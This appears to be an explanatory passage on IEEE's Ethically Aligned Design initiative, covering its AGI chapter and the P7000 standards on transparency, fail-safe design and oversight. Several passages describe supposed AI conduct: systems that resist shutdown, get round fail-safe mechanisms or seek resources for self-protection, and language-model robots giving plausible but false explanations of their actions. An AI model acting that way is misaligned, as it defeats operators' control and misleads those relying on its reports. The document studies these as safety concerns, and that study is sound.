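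The two ideas came from different groups of researchers. A Carnegie Council report on workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, describes an attempt to bring together people from "machine ethics" and "value alignment" to explore ways to collaborate. The participants disagreed over whether to concentrate on AGI or on nearer-term systems, and the report raises the question of whether near-term work lays foundations for controlling AGI. Bourgon sat on both IEEE committees, but the draft does not reconcile the committees' vocabulary.

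The AGI and values committees also disagree about universal norms. The AGI chapter ends by asking developers to adopt Bostrom's "common good principle", under which superintelligence should serve all humanity and "widely shared ethical ideals". The values committee had dismissed a universal set of norms as unrealistic and relied on the norms of particular communities instead. That approach suits a robot in one hospital, but a system that affected the whole world would have no single community whose norms its designers could adopt. The AGI committee therefore needed shared ideals, but it did not explain how to identify them.

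### What happened to the chapter

IEEE kept the chapter in the 2017 version but presented it more sceptically. IEEE's *Executive Summary* placed it under "Future Technology Concerns", together with autonomous weapons, emotional machines and mixed reality. The title now referred to "Alleged" AGI, and IEEE added "according to some theories" to the claim that unintended behaviour would become more dangerous. IEEE still stated, without that qualifier, that probably not every design for AGI could be aligned with human interests.

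IEEE gave no reason for the new wording. It would have pleased the Japanese participants who thought the subject made the document too futuristic. It also matched what Karachalios wanted from the Initiative. According to the news site Inverse, he hoped at the release of the 2017 version to overcome "current sensationalism and fears". Neither point shows who asked for the change.

The 2019 edition has eleven chapters and omits those on AGI and weapons. In the acknowledgements, IEEE said it could not include them "for timing reasons", and gave the same reason for omitting a chapter on extended reality, the new name for mixed reality. Of the four subjects under "Future Technology Concerns", only emotional machines kept a chapter. IEEE added that it might publish the missing chapters in *Ethically Aligned Design* or elsewhere once their review was complete and IEEE had accepted them. This indicates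 that the review was unfinished, but not whether anyone objected to the content.

The AGI committee still existed in 2019, with Bourgon and Mallah as its chairs, but the 2019 edition left out its advice and the weapons committee's demand for meaningful human control. Today IEEE promotes "Safety by Design" for generative AI under the renewed Initiative. The phrase resembles the AGI committee's "safe by design", but IEEE uses it to mean building safety into a system throughout its life and does not repeat the test of whether the system would be safe without restraints.

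### Later proposals and laws

Two of the committee's recommendations, on review and on protecting staff, resemble a proposal and a law from 2025. This does not show that the draft influenced either. The committee had borrowed the idea of review boards from medicine and social science, and others could have done the same.

The committee hoped that review boards would follow standards or best practices that the whole field developed, perhaps through the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016. The Future of Life Institute (2025), Mallah's organisation at the time of the draft, proposed treating AI like other high-impact industries, with legally binding safety standards that would encourage companies to compete in meeting them. Unlike a company's own review board, such standards would answer part of Nippoldt's complaint about self-regulation.

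California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to responsible people within the company. This goes further than the committee's request, which was only that institutions encourage such staff to speak up. But the committee also wanted staff to be free to warn the wider AI research community, and the Act does not protect those warnings.

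## From the draft to engineering standards

The Initiative hoped that engineering standards would add the detail that critics found missing from its principles. IEEE had already approved three standards projects when the 2016 draft appeared: P7000, on handling ethical concerns during design; P7001, on transparency; and P7002, on data privacy. In the draft, IEEE described these projects as a sign of the Initiative's "pragmatic influence". They grew out of the Initiative's work earlier in 2016, so they could not have resulted from the finished draft or the public comments on it.

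### The route from idea to standard

A committee of the Initiative can propose a standard, but one of IEEE's technical societies has to sponsor the project and the IEEE-SA Standards Board has to approve it. The proposal is a "project authorization request" that gives the title, scope and sponsor. One such request, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), became project P7009. Havens submitted it on 5 May 2017, and the board approved it on 15 June, with the Reliability Society as sponsor.

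A working group of volunteers then writes the text. Members of the P7009 group could consult a list of published research, described in *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base* by Kenneth Wallace, who later chaired the group. The list had 263 entries in December 2022 and eventually grew to 505, some of them for a follow-on project. Wallace warned that a work's presence on the list does not show that it influenced the standard.

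When the text is ready, IEEE-SA forms a group of voters from people with an interest in the subject. At least 75 per cent of them must return a ballot, and at least 75 per cent of those voting for or against must be in favour. The working group must answer the voters' comments, and if it changes the text substantially, the voters see it again. The 2016 draft did not go through a comparable process.

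The ballot on P7009 ran from November 2023 to March 2024. The board approved the standard in May and IEEE (2024) published it in July, seven years after approving the project. The original form gave the group until the end of 2021, so IEEE must have extended the deadline. The standard on algorithmic bias took about as long. Horizon, a research institute at the University of Nottingham, congratulated those involved on a "7-year journey" in *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* (the correct number is P7003). Large language models went from research to mass use in that time, so the field changed while a group that began in 2017 was still writing its standard.

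### IEEE 7000: from values to requirements

IEEE 7000-2021, approved in 2021, sets out a process for design teams and does not prescribe particular values. The values committee had preferred norms, but the P7000 group started from values and left it to people to turn each one into requirements that engineers can build and test.

The process has four main stages. The examples here apply them to Emma, the alcoholic patient with a care robot, and do not come from the standard.

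1. **Explore the context.** The team describes how and where the system will work, and whom it will affect besides its users. For Emma's robot, this would include her doctor, her family and visiting nurses.
2. **Elicit values.** The team and stakeholders ask what benefits and harms would follow from wide use of the system, how it would affect people's character, and which duties it might lead them to neglect. The questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, and a team can add a local ethical tradition. The team then ranks the values it has found, perhaps with Emma's health and independence near the top.
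3. **Define ethical requirements.** The team states what each value demands of the system. Independence might require that the robot always gives Emma a reason for refusing a request and a way to appeal to a person.
4. **Design according to risk.** The team looks for anything that could defeat a requirement, judges how serious it would be, and chooses technical or organisational controls. If nobody answers Emma's appeals at night, the control might be a staffed telephone line.

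The team also records which features serve each value, so an outsider can find out why the robot behaves as it does. This is close to the "explicit rationale" that the values committee had wanted.

In *The Power of Ethics* (2024), Kathrin Bednar and Sarah Spiekermann studied the questions used in the second stage. One of their cases was a telemedicine platform. Participants planned the product both in the ordinary way and with questions from the three ethical theories, and these questions brought up risks and benefits that ordinary planning had missed. This supports the method as a way of finding problems, although the study measured ideas rather than finished products, and Spiekermann had helped lead the P7000 working group.

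A company could complete every stage of the IEEE 7000 process and still rank its values badly. Conformity with the standard shows that a team considered ethical questions and documented its answers. This is useful to an auditor, but it does not certify that the product is ethical.

In 2022 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022. It now belongs to a family of standards on managing a system's life cycle, so engineers may come across it even when they aren't looking for guidance on ethics.

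### IEEE 7001: from a button to a scale

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists P7001 among the early projects, with an approved scope that included "measurable, testable levels of transparency". The general principles committee used the same words in the draft, so it was recommending a standard that IEEE had already begun. Winfield, who co-chaired the committee, also led the P7001 working group.

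*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains how the group made transparency testable. For each audience, the group defined levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5. Each level above 0 describes a property that a system either has or lacks, so an assessor only has to check whether it is present. A well-designed system would already meet level 1 or could easily be made to, and the higher levels go beyond normal practice.

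The 2016 committee had named five audiences, and all five survived with small changes:

- **Users** were to have the "why-did-you-do-that button". It became level 3 of their scale, above a user manual (level 1) and an interactive guide or simulation (level 2). At level 4 the robot can also answer questions about the future, such as what it would do if the user fell. The group left level 5 undefined.
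- **The wider public** now includes bystanders. At level 1 a system must make clear that it is a machine, and higher levels cover warnings and information about the data it collects.
- **Certifiers** were to see the algorithms and how the makers had verified them. They start with documents, and at higher levels may need a simulation, the source code or details of the training data.
- **Accident investigators** were to have a flight recorder, which the group turned into a complete scale.
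- **Lawyers and expert witnesses** can use evidence about the company as well as the machine, including its quality management and its assessment of ethical risks. The 2016 committee had also listed judges and juries here.

The scale for accident investigators is cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3. Winfield and colleagues gave this shortened version for robots:

| Level | What investigators get |
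|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | A dated and timed log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's physical actions |
| 3 | A log in an established format that also covers high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools from the designers for visualising the log |

Levels 1 and 2 were technically easy in 2021. Level 3 was harder because most kinds of robot had no established format for such logs, and level 4 requires access to the inner workings of the control system.

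The paper applies the scales to two invented products. One is RoboTED, a talking teddy bear with cameras for eyes and an internet connection. An earlier study of its ethical risks had found that it kept no log, which made accidents almost impossible to investigate. With a recorder added, it reaches level 2 for investigators. The other is a hospital vacuum cleaner, for which the makers choose level 3. They reject the higher levels because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. One of the more useful things about the scheme is that a company must explain why it stopped at a certain level and cannot leave the matter out.

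However, the minimum for compliance is very low. A system only has to reach level 1 for a single audience, so a robot with only a suitable manual would pass. Winfield and colleagues acknowledged that a claim of compliance alone would be "misleading" and wanted companies to report a level for every audience. They left the choice of adequate levels to a separate assessment of ethical risk.

They also admitted that the standard gives no detailed advice on how to achieve transparency, which is close to what Hagendorff had said of the IEEE guidelines. Members of the group had disagreed over whether a raw log is enough or whether the system should interpret it, since an interpretation can introduce errors. Explanations can also make people trust a system too much. This problem has become more pressing since 2021, because a robot that runs on a language model can easily give a fluent answer to "why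 did you do that?" that may have little to do with the real cause. The group's definition requires transparent information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour, so a button that produced plausible stories would not meet it.

IEEE accepted the finished *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* by Winfield, Watson and colleagues (2022) in December 2021 and published it in March 2022.

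### The rest of the series

Of the fifteen projects numbered P7000 to P7014, ten have produced published documents, three are still in development, and two no longer appear in IEEE's current portfolio of AI standards or its current list of *PARs Under Development*. The years below are years of approval. A "recommended practice" gives advice, while a standard in the strict sense contains requirements.

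| Number | Subject | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7002 | Data privacy | Standard (2022) |
| 7003 | Algorithmic bias | Standard (2024) |
| P7004 | Children's and students' data | In development |
| 7005 | Employers' use of staff data | Standard (2021) |
| P7006 | Personal AI agents for data | No longer listed |
| 7007 | Formal vocabulary for ethical robotics | Standard (2021) |
| P7008 | Nudging by machines | In development |
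| 7009 | Fail-safe design | Standard (2024) |
| 7010 | Effects on human wellbeing | Recommended practice (2020) |
| P7011 | Trustworthiness of news sources | In development |
| 7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | Standard (2025) |
| P7013 | Automated facial analysis | No longer listed |
| 7014 | Imitation of empathy | Standard (2024) |

IEEE has since added projects on subjects that include virtual worlds, human–robot interaction and generative AI.

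P7006 and P7013 have presumably lapsed. P7006 was the closest match to the data committee's "algorithmic guardian". Part of that idea survives in IEEE 7012, in which people choose their own privacy terms from a list kept by a neutral body and offer them to companies. Software can act for both sides, and each side keeps a record of the agreement.

P7013 dealt with facial recognition, a more contentious technology. According to Biometric Update's *IEEE takes on biometric standards for facial recognition to avoid social harms*, officials in Somerville and Oakland had cited the lack of technical standards as a reason for banning it. Outside the series, IEEE has published a standard on technical requirements for face recognition, but P7013, which was meant to address the social concerns, did not produce one.

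IEEE approved P7008, the project for the *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, in June 2017, on the same day as the project on fail-safe design. P7008 was still active in 2026.

### Whether any standard takes up the AGI chapter

None of the published standards in the series is about AGI. The P7001 group explicitly excluded AGI and machine consciousness, and said that IEEE could update the standard when necessary.

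Fail-safe design comes nearest to what the AGI committee had requested, which was systems that fail gracefully and let their operators shut them down. In its abstract for 7009, IEEE promises methods and tools for effective fail-safe mechanisms but does not mention AGI. The search terms that Wallace listed for the group's evidence base include "fail-safe", "anomaly", "monitor" and "robust" in various forms, but not "corrigible", "shutdown" or "superintelligence". This is only weak evidence that the group was not focused on AGI, since it did not limit its reading to those terms.

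The two problems are also different. A fail-safe mechanism brings a system to a safe state when something goes wrong, such as a broken sensor. The AGI committee was worried about a system with no broken parts that resists being switched off. An engineer could use a fail-safe mechanism against such a system, but would have to design it assuming that the system might try to bypass it.

Two newer projects come closer to the subject. In November 2024 IEEE approved P7009.1, on intervening when an autonomous system behaves anomalously. In March 2026 it approved a project on trustworthy generative and agentic AI in business ("agentic" systems carry out tasks by themselves). The scope of the second project includes continuous monitoring and procedures for escalating problems, but excludes controls on "multi-step autonomous planning" and mechanisms for correcting an agent's behaviour. The AGI committee's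 argument about resources and self-protection applied to systems that plan ahead, so this project leaves out the part of the problem that mattered most to the committee.

Another group is working on P7999, a standard for ethics oversight in organisations that use AI. Companion projects cover the qualifications of the people involved and the certification of the organisations. If P7999 succeeds, it could give review boards like those the AGI committee recommended some of the detail they lacked.

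### Adoption

In January 2023 IEEE (2023) began offering its AI ethics standards for free to encourage organisations to use them. IEEE also runs a certification program, CertifAIEd, whose mark is meant to help products stand out in the market. IEEE promotes both without saying how many organisations use the standards or hold the mark. Download counts would not show how many organisations use the standards, because an engineer can read a standard without following it.

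A 2025 IEEE newsletter concedes that nobody can feasibly measure how well an AI system follows the principles of ethically aligned design without a uniform program for checking conformity. Its example is an organisation that wants to show a regulator that it conforms to six IEEE standards and, without such a program, would face a separate audit for each. This is a serious gap after nearly a decade of work on the series. It also means that limited evidence about adoption does not prove that adoption is low.

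### Influence on policy

Many official documents share themes with *Ethically Aligned Design*, but this is poor evidence that it influenced them, because dozens of other sets of principles share the same themes. A citation is better evidence, though it shows only that the writers knew the work.

Two European Union advisory groups referred to the Initiative's work. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies mentioned *Ethically Aligned Design* in its 2018 statement on AI. The Commission's expert group on AI named the P7000 series in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* as an example of how standards could help put ethics into practice. The OECD's 2019 AI principles and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation do not cite *Ethically Aligned Design*, so this section does not count their similarities to it as references.

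The EU's AI Act gives standards a legal role but gives IEEE no direct part in it. Authorities presume that a high-risk system meets one of the Act's requirements if its provider has followed a "harmonised standard" that covers that requirement. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and it must publish a reference to each one in the EU's *Official Journal* before the presumption applies. A company that follows IEEE 7001 may find it easier to document its system, but it does not gain this presumption.

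IEEE's work can still enter European standards indirectly. In 2023 the Commission's Joint Research Centre compared IEEE standards with the proposed AI Act and found material in several of them that the European committees could use. CEN and CENELEC can also adopt ISO and IEC texts, so they could adopt the international version of IEEE 7000. The Commission would still have to accept the result, and IEEE 7000 lets each team rank its own values, which fits awkwardly with a law that sets fixed requirements.

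### Voluntary standards as a tool of governance

In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Peter Cihon argued that international standards could spread good safety practices among competing AI developers in different countries and build trust. Standards bodies already know how to reach agreement between rivals. Their standards can also gain force when large customers require suppliers to comply or governments write them into law, and world trade rules encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards.

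A company can ignore a voluntary standard whenever compliance costs too much. *IEEE 7010* (2020), a paper on the wellbeing standard, describes the standard as a voluntary industry standard and part of private-sector self-governance. Nippoldt, the software tester who commented on the 2017 version, had said this arrangement failed in other industries. Companies adopted Wi-Fi because devices that could not connect to others were hard to sell. They have less commercial reason to add a decision log to a robot, because the robot works without one and the log's absence matters only after an accident.

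Cihon's answer works only where someone makes the standard compulsory. Public purchasing is a plausible place to start, and in 2025 IEEE published a standard, IEEE 3119, to help governments buy AI systems responsibly. A hospital could also require IEEE 7001 in its contracts, but it would have to name the level and the audience, because the standard's minimum is so low that a user manual could satisfy a contract requiring only "compliance".

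Cihon credited IEEE with addressing ethical concerns, but he also thought the standards work then under way might fail to produce a culture of safety in fundamental research. He noted the conspicuous absence from the standards committees of leading AI laboratories that shared this concern. The 2026 project on agentic AI excludes planning controls, which suggests that his worry about the content of the standards was justified.

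### The Initiative in 2025 and 2026

The Initiative's executive committee agreed in 2023 to renew it as "2.0", and the Initiative now focuses on generative AI. In its current introduction to the Initiative, IEEE mentions large language models and the use of AI in critical infrastructure, and calls for "a demonstrated safety-first principle".

Its main planned publication is a report called *Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance*. IEEE wants governance to move from reducing risks to "Safety by Design". The two are harder to separate than the title implies, because a designer has to ask what might go wrong before building in safety. In IEEE's own standards work, teams using 7000 choose controls according to risk, and the P7001 group relied on risk assessment to decide how much transparency a system needs.

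IEEE continues to develop standards alongside the report. In 2026 it published 7014.1, a recommended practice on general-purpose AI that imitates empathy while acting as a person's partner. Its working groups are also drafting standards on AI systems that affect children and on organisations' readiness for AI, as well as a recommended practice on safety and trust between people and robots at home.
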